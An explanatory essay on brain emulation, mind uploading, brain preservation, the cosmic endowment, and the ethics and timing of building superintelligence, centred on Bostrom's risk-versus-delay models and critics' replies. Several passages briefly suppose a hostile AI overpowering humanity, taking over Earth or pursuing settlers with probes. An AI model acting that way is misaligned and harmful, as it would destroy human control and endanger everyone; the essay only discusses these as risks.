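# Virtual immortality, emulated minds and the cosmic endowment as good outcomes of advanced AI

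## What emulated minds, preserved brains and the cosmic endowment are

Virtual immortality is the idea that a person could live indefinitely as a computer model of their brain. Writers on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often discuss it together with the settlement of space, because they expect the same burst of new technology to make both possible. One essay summarised in Cold Takes' *most important century ebook* starts with copying minds into computers and ends with a stable civilisation that spans the galaxy. Whether that would be good depends partly on facts about brains and galaxies, and partly on whose welfare counts.

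### Whole brain emulation

A whole brain emulation (emulation for short) is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave and change as that brain would. The standard account is Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a technical roadmap that grew out of an Oxford workshop. They divide the work into three steps. First, researchers must scan a brain in enough detail to capture its cells and the connections between them. Software must then turn the images into a model by tracing each neuron, finding the synapses (the junctions where neurons pass signals), identifying cell types and estimating how each part behaves. Finally, a computer must run the model, along with a simulated body and possibly simulated surroundings.

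Sandberg and Bostrom suppose that a full inventory of a brain's low-level parts, and rules for how those parts change from moment to moment, would be enough to emulate it without anyone understanding how it produces thought. The rest should emerge when the model runs. This depends on what they call scale separation: at some level between the atom and the whole brain, finer detail must stop affecting what happens on larger scales, much as a programmer can predict what a computer will do without following its electric currents. They concede that whole brain emulation is infeasible if no such level exists.

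Sandberg and Bostrom took the word "emulation" from computer science. A simulation may match only another system's outputs, whereas an emulation reproduces the inner workings that produce them. Brains are noisy, and even two perfect copies would diverge, so Sandberg and Bostrom ask only that an emulation stay within the range of what the original might have done.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference with a language model that has learned from one person's diary. Such a chatbot can write in the author's style and repeat the author's opinions. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make something up, while a true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. The trouble is one of information: a diary contains far too little to pin down the state of the brain that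 wrote it. (Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, and the most complete working models are of worms and flies.)

An emulation also differs from a mind that engineers design from scratch. The wider term "digital mind" covers any computer system capable of subjective experience, whether its makers copied it from a brain or designed it. An emulation that behaved perfectly but felt nothing would not be a digital mind. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 experts about such systems. The median respondent gave an 88% probability that some brain simulations could in principle have experiences, against 70% for machine-learning systems, the family that includes today's chatbots. But respondents thought machine learning was more likely to produce the first digital mind, with a median probability of 50%, against 15% for a brain simulation. Caviola and Saad warn that their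 sample probably leans towards people who take digital minds seriously, so the change in ranking is more informative than how high the probabilities are.

High confidence in brain simulations fits naturally with functionalism, the view that a mind depends on how its parts work together, not on what they are made of. Sandberg and Bostrom separate such questions from the engineering. Their goals for the field start with a parts list and progress to a model that behaves like a generic human being, then to one that retains most of one person's memories and skills. They place two goals above these: a model that has experiences, and a model that really continues the original person. They include these two for completeness but don't examine them, because they say nobody quite knows how to test for them.

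### Three ways to upload one patient

Uploading is any procedure meant to move a person from a brain to a computer by emulating the brain. Chalmers (2014) describes three such procedures in *Mind Uploading*, and his imaginary patient, Dave, can illustrate all of them.

In Chalmers's example of destructive uploading, technicians freeze Dave's brain and record the neurons and their connections layer by layer, destroying the brain in the process. They then load the record into a computer and run the model, which Chalmers calls DigiDave. Many people expect this form of uploading to be feasible first. A major advantage of scanning dead tissue is that a laboratory can take as long as it likes.

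Dave can stay awake throughout gradual uploading. Tiny machines enter his brain, and each attaches to a single neuron, learns to imitate it and then takes over its function, perhaps sending the processing to an outside computer by radio. In one version, silicon circuits replace 1% of his brain each month, so that after 100 months nothing biological remains. If every replacement works perfectly, Dave's behaviour never changes, and he need not notice the process.

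Nondestructive uploading copies the brain without destroying it. The tiny machines might record how Dave's neurons behave without replacing them. A scanner outside the skull might also record what every neuron and synapse does, though Chalmers did not expect such a scanner soon. After the upload, Dave still has his original brain and body, and a copy with the same memories runs on a computer. Chalmers calls the original BioDave and the copy DigiDave.

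The last case is awkward because both of them remember being Dave. Philosophers call it branching when one person has two or more equally good successors, though it is disputable whether BioDave and DigiDave are equally good. If DigiDave is conscious, he is psychologically continuous with Dave, meaning that overlapping chains of memory, character and intention link the two. Some philosophers think this is enough for survival. Others hold that a person lasts only as long as the brain or the living body does, in which case the destructive procedure kills Dave and leaves a copy. Chalmers leans towards the view that people survive uploading, but he would hesitate before the destructive kind and accept the gradual kind.

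### Preserved brains

Chalmers also concedes that no adequate procedure may arrive in his lifetime. This is why people are interested in brain preservation, which means chemically fixing or cooling a brain so that its structure lasts until someone might read or revive it. In cryonics, a company stores the brain or the whole body at low temperature shortly after death. Chemical fixation is already routine in neuroscience. Laboratories use it when they make a connectome, a map of a brain's neurons and the connections between them, but they do this to study the tissue, not to revive anyone.

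A future doctor might revive a preserved brain, which Chalmers compares to waking from a long coma. A future laboratory might instead scan the brain and run an emulation without reviving it, in which case the person survives only if uploading counts as survival. Death may already have destroyed much of the brain's information, and Chalmers grants that nobody knows whether cryonics preserves enough of it. Zanichelli and colleagues list three capabilities that emulation needs, and one of them, recording brain activity, requires a living subject. For a preserved brain, researchers would have to infer activity from structure, which they cannot yet do reliably.

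For people who leave no brain, Chalmers considers reconstruction from records: brain scans, genetic material, video, writings and the testimony of friends. He thinks a sufficiently advanced AI could perhaps reconstruct much of a person from these. The diary example is a reason to doubt this, at least when the records are mostly words. A system built from them might imitate the dead person very well and still lack most of what that person remembered.

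### The cosmic endowment and how it could be lost

The cosmic endowment is the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. It is finite, even if the universe is not, because the expansion of space is speeding up. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculates that a light signal leaving Earth today will never reach a galaxy that is now more than 16.5 billion light years away. Ord calls the region within that distance the affectable universe. The observable universe is much larger, with a radius of 46.4 billion light years, because light from its far edge set out when everything was closer together.

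Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so the affectable universe takes up (16.5/46.4)³ of the observable one, or about 4.5%. Ord therefore writes that humanity could affect fewer than 5% of the galaxies now in view, a share that is constantly shrinking. The figure is an upper limit, because spacecraft travel more slowly than light, and it assumes that the leading model of cosmic expansion is right. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay on the consequences of very fast technological change, puts the number of reachable galaxies at about 10 billion. Even cautious estimates of how many lives they could support far exceed the number of people who have ever lived.

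An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent loss of most of the future's potential value. Humanity could survive and still lose that value, for example under a tyranny that never ends.

Lock-in is a broader notion. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a study of whether institutions could last for millions of years, defines it as an event after which some important feature of the long-term future is far less uncertain than before. Extinction is a lock-in event by this definition. Another would be many independent groups leaving for space in different directions, if this made worldwide coordination permanently impossible. Lock-in can also be desirable, since a society might want to make certain basic rights permanent.

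Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) defined lock-in by what is almost impossible to change. *AGI and Lock-in* drops that wording because it does not specify who would be trying to make the change. It acknowledges that its own definition also has a drawback, because a rash decision and the conclusion a society settles on after centuries of reflection can both count as lock-in, although most people would judge them very differently.

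Lock-in would be easier at technological maturity, when nearly every important technology has been invented, because no new machine could then upset the existing order. It would also be easier under defence dominance, when technology makes territory much easier to hold than to take, because whoever settles a star system first may keep it.

### Why AGI would bring both closer

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do all tasks at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. The argument that either would speed up emulation and space settlement starts with growth in research effort. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, total research effort currently grows by less than 5% a year, while AI's contribution grows hundreds of times faster. Even in the essay's cautious scenario, AI research effort keeps growing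 fivefold a year for a decade after it matches human effort, a total increase of about ten million times. Making a century of progress in ten years would take perhaps a 600-fold increase if thinking were the only bottleneck. The essay raises this to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, which is still far less than the increase in its cautious scenario.

Emulation research might speed up less than other research. The essay expects less acceleration where research has to wait for expensive or slow experiments, as much of brain science does. But AI already traces neurons through microscope images, which people used to do by hand at far greater expense. *AGI and Lock-in* treats it as plausible that emulation would follow soon after AGI. Some of Caviola and Saad's respondents doubted that emulations would ever exist and expected them, if at all, in the distant future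 or after AGI, though AI could bring the date forward. Medicine may matter sooner to people now alive. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) expects superintelligence to produce cures and treatments against ageing, and he mentions uploading with regular backup copies as a more radical possibility that his argument doesn't need.

Space settlement depends more on industry. Today, the supply of workers limits how fast output can grow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that output might double every few years or even months if AI and robots could do nearly all of the work, including mining materials, building factories and assembling more machines. An economy growing that fast could have the resources to send probes to other stars. The first probes would need to carry only information and enough machinery to start a new civilisation on arrival, without any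 living passengers. Because an emulated mind is information, it could in principle travel the same way.

### Whose lives count

Suppose there are two outcomes. In outcome A, the 8 billion people now alive each get another 1,000 good years, and nobody is born after them. In outcome B, the same 8 billion live another 40 years on average, and a trillion people born later each live for 80 years. Every year of life in either outcome is equally good. Outcome A contains 8 trillion years of good life, and outcome B contains a little over 80 trillion.

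On the total view, an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, no matter who exists to enjoy it, so B is about ten times as good as A. On the person-affecting view, only effects on people who exist or will exist anyway matter. The trillion newcomers exist only in B, and their absence from A harms nobody, so only the present 8 billion people count. They get 8 trillion years in A and 0.32 trillion in B, so A is 25 times as good.

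The choice of view can change the advice about AI. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, if all possible future people count, lowering existential risk could justify even a very long delay in technology. In 2026 he took a person-affecting perspective and compared superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. The patient may gain by waiting for a better surgeon, but the illness continues in the meantime.

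The views also differ on uploading. On the person-affecting view, DigiDave's long and happy life benefits Dave only if DigiDave is Dave, or at least carries on what mattered in Dave's survival. On the total view, that life adds value as long as DigiDave is conscious, even if he isn't Dave.

Those who would fill the universe with good lives usually start from the total view, so they see the cosmic endowment as by far the largest thing at stake. Others would first save the people alive now, who face death within decades and could be the last generation to do so. Some would keep the future open because only a narrow range of likely futures may capture most of the achievable value, as Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) puts it. For that reason, Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* considers delaying space settlement. Still others reject endless life and expansion altogether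 because they think a good human life and a good civilisation have limits.

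## The case for filling the universe with good lives

Nearly all starlight falls on empty space and benefits nobody. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, counts this as a loss, because an advanced civilisation could use the energy to support people whose lives are worth living. Each year of delay loses the lives that year's energy could have supported. Bostrom estimates how many, and argues that anyone concerned about this loss should care more about making progress safe than about making it fast.

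### The lives lost to delay

Bostrom limits the estimate to the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way and, on his figures, about 10¹³ (ten trillion) stars. He cites an earlier estimate that a planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations a second. Running a human mind would take perhaps 10¹⁷ operations a second, and he thinks simulating convincing surroundings would add little to that. One star could therefore run 10²⁵ emulated people at once, and the supercluster 10³⁸. If each lives for about a century, a century's delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or about 10²⁹ for every second of delay, by his figure.

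Bostrom also makes a lower estimate for readers who doubt that a computer can run a mind. If 10 billion biological people could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ of them, and each second of delay would prevent more than 10¹³ lives, over a thousand times the Earth's present population. The supercluster could hold 10¹⁵ times as many emulated people, but his case doesn't depend on emulation because the lower estimate is enough to support it.

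He must assume that the lost lives would have been good to count their loss as a loss of value. He calls this a weak assumption, since most people think that ordinary lives today are worth living, and a civilisation able to settle a supercluster could probably provide at least tolerable conditions. Critics who fear vast suffering in space resist this step because a civilisation able to provide such conditions might not do so.

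He must also assume that value adds up, so that a happy life counts for no less because many other people are happy or because it comes later. Someone who values friendship, noble character or art as well as pleasure can accept this, provided they think more of these things is better. They can also value something like variety, which might stop growing once the population is large, as long as some other important part of the good keeps adding up.

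### Why safety outweighs speed

Bostrom argues that reducing the risk of civilisation destroying itself matters far more than settling the supercluster sooner. On this estimate, settling it one second sooner would add 10²⁹ lives, but a civilisation that destroys itself first would never settle it at all.

Suppose that a settled supercluster would support good lives at a steady rate for a billion years. A ten-year delay in settling it would mean losing ten of those years, while one percentage point of existential risk would mean losing, in expectation, a hundredth of the total, or 10 million years. Bostrom estimates that lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years, because galaxies last for billions. If we assume a billion years, a decade's delay is worth accepting if it lowers the risk by more than a millionth of a percentage point.

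This result depends on how long the future lasts and hardly at all on how many people live in it. If the supercluster could support only a thousandth as many people, both sides of the comparison would shrink by the same factor. Discounting affects the result much more. If each year counts for 0.1% less than the year before, an endless run of equally good years is worth only 1,000 undiscounted ones, and a percentage point of risk is worth about ten years' delay. Bostrom says that the waste would still be enormous with some discounting. That may be true, but even a low constant rate would remove the lopsided trade-off between risk and delay.

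He concludes that utilitarians who hold the total view should make reducing existential risk their first, second, third and fourth priority. He later offered a rule of thumb called Maxipok, quoted in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, which says that people pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule applies only to impartial action, so parents who put their own children first don't break it. It also treats all OK outcomes alike, an approach MacAskill and Assadi (2026) dispute in *Against Maxipok*.

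### People who might never exist

On a person-affecting view, Bostrom has counted losses that nobody suffers, because people who never exist cannot be worse off. Defenders of the total view answer that an outcome can be better without being better for anyone. They point out that most people think it wrong to conceive a child who is certain to live briefly and in agony, although that child would otherwise not have existed. If misery counts against creating someone, happiness should apparently count in favour. Critics usually reply that the miserable child has a complaint against whoever created it, whereas a child who never exists has no complaint.

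Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, cites the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison between a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the second many times worse, and many people agree. Their reason may not be the loss of future people, since extinction would also end every culture, all art and science, and every project that earlier generations left unfinished. A modest civilisation that lasted on Earth would preserve all of these, so Parfit's example supports survival more strongly than it supports filling a supercluster.

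Bostrom replies that people who reject the total view should still care a lot about settlement. If nobody now alive will benefit from it, sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of them, a disaster of roughly the same order as world poverty or disease. But he thinks it would be overconfident to give less than a 1% chance that some of them will live long enough to benefit, perhaps through a breakthrough against ageing. They might then enjoy billions of subjective years with enlarged minds. Whether a 1% chance of that outweighs everything else depends on whether such lives keep getting better as their resources grow. Today extra money adds little once people have the basics, and Bostrom can say only that future technology may change this. He also accepts that Maxipok no longer follows on this view, because ageing may kill people now alive before settlement begins, so a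 person-affecting utilitarian has to weigh speed against safety.

### Tiny chances of vast value

With so many lives at stake, even a tiny change in risk has a huge expected value. In 2013 Bostrom considered a future in which humanity never leaves Earth and 10¹⁶ people are still to live. Cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth at least 100 million lives, a claim that Thorstad (2023) examines in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. A donor who could either buy that cut or save a million people for certain would save a hundred times as many lives in expectation by buying the cut, but the chance that it would make any difference is one in 100 million. Some philosophers consider this gamble fanatical and would ignore chances that small.

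Ignoring tiny probabilities has awkward results. If a million donors each passed up a one-in-100-million reduction in existential risk, together they would give up a full percentage point of safety. A whole society can also change the odds by more than a single donor can. Ord puts the existential risk of this century at one in six, so governments could plausibly hope to reduce it by whole percentage points. The charge of fanaticism doesn't fit a government that tries, though it fits a lone donor better, especially one who doesn't know whether others will join in.

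Thorstad makes a different objection, that a cut this small on paper would be enormous in practice. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, existential risk would have to stay below about two in a million per century. Many people who worry about existential risk put it at 15 to 20% for this century, roughly 100,000 times higher.

### How long the future is likely to last

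Bostrom's exchange rate assumes that a civilisation that survives its present dangers could last for billions of years. Thorstad accepts the total view for the sake of argument and asks what follows if the dangers never pass.

If every century has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r, the expected future is worth v(1 − r)/r. That equals the value of four centuries at a risk of 20% and 999 centuries at a risk of 0.1%. Surviving the present century is worth v/r, including the value of the century itself. An action that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by fr, so its value is fr × v/r, or fv. The risk cancels out because a higher risk leaves more to remove but also lowers the expected value of the future. Eliminating this century's risk is therefore worth one extra century, however high the risk was.

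On this model, taking one percentage point off a 20% risk is worth five years, compared with 10 million years on Bostrom's reasoning. Persistent risk acts like a discount rate, because a later century counts only if people survive to see it.

Thorstad then allows later centuries to be better than earlier ones. If settlers spread in all directions at a fixed speed, the volume they occupy grows with the cube of time, and value might grow with it. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, as a multiple of the present century's value.

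| How the value of a century grows | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 0.2% per century |
|---|---|---|
| No growth | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| In proportion to time | 0.5 | 50 |
| With the square of time | 4.5 | 49,950 |
| With the cube of time | 60.5 | 75 million |

Settlement can therefore make reducing risk enormously valuable, but mainly when the risk is already low. This is awkward for campaigners who say both that the risk is very high and that reducing it matters more than anything else.

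The assumed risk of extinction also affects practical choices. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost-effectiveness of a hypothetical $250 billion programme against biological catastrophe, assuming that Earth would otherwise have a population of 10 billion for a million years. In one of their three models, the programme cost $18 to $50 per year of life saved. When Thorstad added a 20% risk of extinction per century from all causes, the cost rose to between $7,100 and $20,000, compared with about $100 for the best health charities. With a 1% risk, the original figures barely changed.

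Campaigners could resolve the difficulty by arguing that the danger is temporary, which Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis. If the risk stays at 20% per century for two centuries and then falls permanently to 0.1%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. If the risk takes 50 centuries to fall, the same cut is worth only a tenth of a century.

Settling space may do little to reduce existential risk in the near future. It would help against asteroids, which are unlikely to strike two planets in quick succession, but Ord puts all natural risks together at only one in 10,000 this century, compared with one in six for total risk. Most of the rest comes from human activity, and Thorstad sees little reason to think that an engineered disease or a hostile AI able to take over the Earth would fail to reach Mars. Distance might protect settlements light years away, but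 those are many millennia off.

Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, replies that only a minority of settlements would have to survive. Some groups would leave Earth for religious or moral reasons and might cut off contact, which would keep out dangerous ideas and hostile software. Distance would also make war between settlements slow and mostly pointless. Readers of Rendall's post objected that a hostile AI could send probes after the isolated settlers. Pluto is only about ten years away by present spacecraft, and a colony there would be far more fragile than the Earth. These objections are strong for settlements in the solar system but weaker for those around other stars, where defenders could have years of warning. However, Thorstad says that settlements around other stars will come too late.

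Wide settlement may add dangers. A forum essay, *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025), lists disasters that a single settlement could start and that could spread across a galaxy. They include self-replicating weapons and vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy all matter in its path. If each of 100,000 settlements had a one-in-a-million chance per century of starting such a disaster, the combined risk would be nearly 10% per century. Nobody knows whether vacuum decay is possible, but if it is, isolation would not protect a settlement from it.

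Politics could end the perilous period sooner. In *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, Jebari and Adler (2025) argue that several theories of international relations predict worldwide governance, perhaps within two centuries. They also argue that such governance would curb arms races and wars between great powers. They concede that the size of the benefit is hard to predict, and a fall in risk from 20% to 0.1% would be two-hundredfold. Thorstad also sets aside the possibility of AI ending the danger, for example if a single system gained the power to manage every other risk.

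Rendall's second post, *Extinction risk and longtermism* (2024), is a better reply because it doesn't depend on any one of these routes being likely. Some dangers, such as the first creation of superintelligence, may arise only once rather than every century. Rendall gives a 5 to 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why not 0.5% or 50%, he could offer only his own judgement.

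Reducing risk is valuable even if the chance of a long future is small. If surviving this century brings a 5% chance of a billion good years, reducing this century's risk by one percentage point adds an expected 500,000 good years. If the chance is only 0.5%, it still adds 50,000. Thorstad's figure of five years is right only for someone almost certain that the risk will stay high for ever, and nobody has good grounds for that much confidence.

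### Others who might settle the same space

All of these sums compare a universe full of good lives with an empty one. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that human extinction might not leave it empty. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation, since the Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years. Even if none did, he sees a roughly 50% chance that aliens would settle this part of the cosmos. (Bostrom allowed for aliens in 2003, noting that the larger the region, the less certain it is that nobody else will get there first.)

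If both chances are 50%, space stays empty in only a quarter of cases. If the newcomers' civilisation would also be as good, on average, as a human one, preventing extinction is worth 75% less than it first appeared. MacAskill gives this figure as an example. A quarter of 10 million years is still 2.5 million, so on the total view safety would remain more important than speed.

The harder problem is that the case now requires comparing civilisations. Someone who expected aliens to do much better than humans could conclude that human survival makes the future worse. AI raises a similar question. MacAskill points out that machines that killed or overpowered humanity would probably go on to build their own civilisation. Those who oppose an AI takeover for the sake of the distant future must therefore believe that this civilisation would be worse than a human one. The total view also counts the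 good lives of conscious machines, so a civilisation wouldn't be worse just because its members were machines.

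## The case for saving the people alive now

On the total view, a delay of 10 million years can be worth accepting for one percentage point of safety, because most of the galaxies will still be there afterwards. But the people now alive would not survive the delay. About 170,000 of them die every day, mostly from ageing and disease. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers only the interests of people now alive and finds that they should often want superintelligence within a few years, even at a serious risk that it kills them all.

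### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to operating on a patient with advanced heart disease. A bypass operation might kill the patient today. Without it, the risk of dying on any one day is small, but it adds up, and the patient can expect to live only a few more months. Some opponents of superintelligence compare building it to Russian roulette instead. Bostrom thinks this is misleading because a person who declines to play Russian roulette is safe, while people will go on dying if they decline superintelligence.

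Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, argue that everyone will die if anyone builds it. Bostrom answers that everyone will also die if nobody builds it. On a strictly person-affecting view, the two outcomes differ only in how many years people lose. Most of his critics think it matters more that people who die of old age usually leave children and a society behind them.

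### How much risk a longer life is worth

The simplest version of the argument compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without superintelligence, people have about 40 years left on average, since life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. Bostrom assumes that with superintelligence, rejuvenation medicine could hold everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that constant risk, a person would live roughly 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

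If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, life expectancy after it is (1 − x) × 1,400 years. This is more than the 40 years expected without a launch as long as x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

The general condition also allows for changes in the quality of life:

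x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly chances of dying before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after. If life afterwards is twice as good, the 97% limit rises to 98.6% and the 33% limit rises to 67%.

The result depends heavily on superintelligence defeating ageing, but it doesn't require certainty that it would. If a safe launch had only a one-in-ten chance of defeating ageing and otherwise changed nothing, life expectancy after it would be 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40, or 176 years, and the limit would still be as high as 77%.

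The model requires only rejuvenation medicine. At a death rate of 0.07% a year, most of the remaining deaths would come from accidents and other external causes. Uploading with regular backups could protect against these too, because someone could restart the latest copy after a fatal accident. Bostrom expects this to make lives vastly longer, provided that an upload is the same person. But it would hardly affect the decision, because even a life expectancy of a million years would raise the limit only from 97% to just under 100%.

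### When waiting is worthwhile

A patient can also postpone an operation in the hope that it becomes safer. In Bostrom's second model, safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe by a fixed fraction each year, while 2.5% of people die each year until the launch.

Suppose the risk is 20% now and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting one year cuts it to 18%, which raises each person's chance of surviving the launch by two percentage points. But each person also has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year and missing an 80% chance at a very long life, which is a loss of two points. The gain and loss roughly cancel, and the best wait is only eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, waiting the first year removes five points of risk, while deaths during that year reduce the chance of a very long life by only about 1.25 points, so it is worth waiting much longer.

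In this model, people should launch once the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), where r is the continuous rate of safety progress. The starting risk affects how long it takes to reach that level but not the level itself. The level is about 3% with progress of 50% a year and 19% with progress of 10%. With progress of 1% it is 69%, because waiting then reduces the risk so little that most of the deaths in the meantime would bring no benefit.

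The table shows the best delay for several starting risks.

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk | 95% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

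(The paper prints 14.3 years where the table above has 31.4. A reader who reran the model in the online discussion of the paper found the mistake, and the paper's own formula confirms it.)

Assuming a constant death rate of 2.5% a year overstates the loss from waiting. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.8% of the world's population. People have 40 years left on average because most of their deaths are decades away. At the lower rate, a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year would justify waiting roughly ten years instead of eight months. The limits of 97% and 33% do not change, because they depend only on average life expectancy.

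People's interests also conflict in ways that averages don't show. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate used in the model for people after a successful launch, so waiting another year adds almost nothing to that person's risk of death, but an 85-year-old may not live another year. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. He adds that many theories of social policy give extra weight to the worst off, which would make the best launch date earlier.

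### Impatience, better lives and diminishing returns

A life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth much less to people who care less about later years. If each year counts for 3% less than the one before, that expectancy is worth about 33 undiscounted years, while an ordinary expectancy of 40 years is worth about 18. If the alternative is never to launch, the highest acceptable risk for an immediate launch then falls from 97% to about 44%. Discounting therefore weakens the case far more than doubts about whether people could live for millions of years do.

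Bostrom next supposes that life after superintelligence would be twice as good. This again makes the date earlier, because even people who survive a delay would have less time in the better life. But however good that life would be, people would still want to wait if the risk were high and falling quickly, since waiting would improve their chance of reaching it.

Finally, he gives extra years less value as a life gets longer. Few people would toss a coin to decide whether to double their remaining years or die immediately. Using estimates from health economics, he assumes that doubling a life makes it only about 1.67 times as valuable, so a person would refuse the coin toss.

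The next table adds these changes one at a time. Each column gives the starting risk and how much of it safety research removes each year.

| What the model includes | 20% risk, 10% a year | 50% risk, 1% a year | 50% risk, 10% a year | 80% risk, 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of life only | 8 months | None | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Also 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
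| Also life twice as good | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Also diminishing value of extra years | 1.1 years | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

In the second column, where safety research is slow, the best delay goes from nothing to 29 years and back to nothing as the assumptions change. Even with every adjustment included, people in that column would launch at a 48% risk of death. The best delay varies less when research removes a tenth of the risk each year and the risk starts high. Bostrom warns readers not to fixate on the exact numbers, which he offers as illustrations of how the assumptions interact.

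### Moving fast, then pausing

Before AGI exists, safety researchers can only study weaker systems and guess which of their methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can test the actual system under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects a burst of progress at that point, followed by diminishing returns as researchers use up the easier ideas.

In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. After AGI arrives, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, and slowly after that. The risk almost halves in those first 1.3 years, which would take more than 12 years at the earlier pace. If the risk is 50% today, the best plan in the model is to pause for 1.3 years once AGI arrives and then launch, at a risk of about 20%. If people could also choose when AGI arrives,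 the best plan would be to get it immediately and take the same pause. They would launch five years sooner, but at a risk of about 26%.

This reasoning, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", depends on a large burst of safety progress and on someone being able to pause, and nobody has established either. The burst is plausible, but Bostrom assumes its size. If it is small, hurrying to AGI would bring the danger forward for little benefit. As for the pause, Bostrom finds it attractive for the leading developer to use up its lead on extra precautions, but he puts present leads at a few months. That might cover the most productive phase, which cuts the risk by about 30%, but not the full 1.3 years. A longer pause would need help from governments or an agreement between competitors.

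He worries about both. A government ban with an exemption for national security could move the work into military hands. An international ban might drive it into secret programmes, require oppressive enforcement, or become permanent. Computer hardware could keep improving during a pause, so that AI advanced dangerously fast when the pause ended. One reader replied that most of these describe a failed pause. That is fair, but people who campaign for a pause cannot be sure they will get a successful one.

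Bostrom also considers replacing a fixed launch date with a rule based on safety test results. In his model, riskier systems fail more often, so a run of passes brings the launch forward and a run of failures delays it. This rule does better than any fixed pause, but only if the people in charge are willing to act on bad results.

### Children, future generations and consent

The strongest criticism is that the model leaves out things people want besides long and pleasant lives. In the discussion on LessWrong, a forum where many people who work on AI safety write, Jan Kulveit pointed out that ordinary people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and may want to live in a world they understand.

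Bostrom replied that the effects of concern for family may cancel out, since grandparents may accept a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while younger people may want an earlier one to save their parents. He also thought that AI could help people understand the world. He said that the wish for humanity to continue belonged in a separate analysis of existential risk, which he had put off and might never write. His point about families is reasonable, but the wish for humanity to continue, unlike concern for family, counts almost entirely in favour of caution.

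Even a little concern for future generations makes the best delay considerably longer. One reader reran the basic model assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy to protect later generations. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay rose from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, while the risk at launch fell from about 19% to 6%. Every launch date in the basic table became at least four years later. In this model, a modest delay reduces existing people's life expectancy only slightly but greatly improves humanity's chances, so a fairly weak preference for humanity's survival outweighs the case for haste.

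Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought it obvious that people have such a preference. He said that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if they all went on to live happily. He added that if earlier generations had followed the model, they would have gambled everything on faint hopes of immortality. Bostrom answered that governments spend much more on their present citizens than on the distant future, and often leave debts to later generations. Habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. He is right about this, and the model does assume indifference.

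The surgery comparison is also weak because a heart patient chooses the operation and risks only their own life, whereas a developer who launches superintelligence risks everyone's. The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, criticises Bostrom's paper for leaving out consent. He doubts that most people would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance of living to 1,000. He concedes that requiring everyone's consent, which would amount to a ban, may be too much, but he thinks developers should at least have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

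When Kulveit raised a similar objection, Bostrom said that working out the consequences of a decision can be useful regardless of who should make it, just as a patient may want an analysis before choosing. He also expected the real decision to come from far-from-ideal processes, so the practical question was how to influence them. These replies defend doing the calculation, but they don't give anyone the right to act on it.

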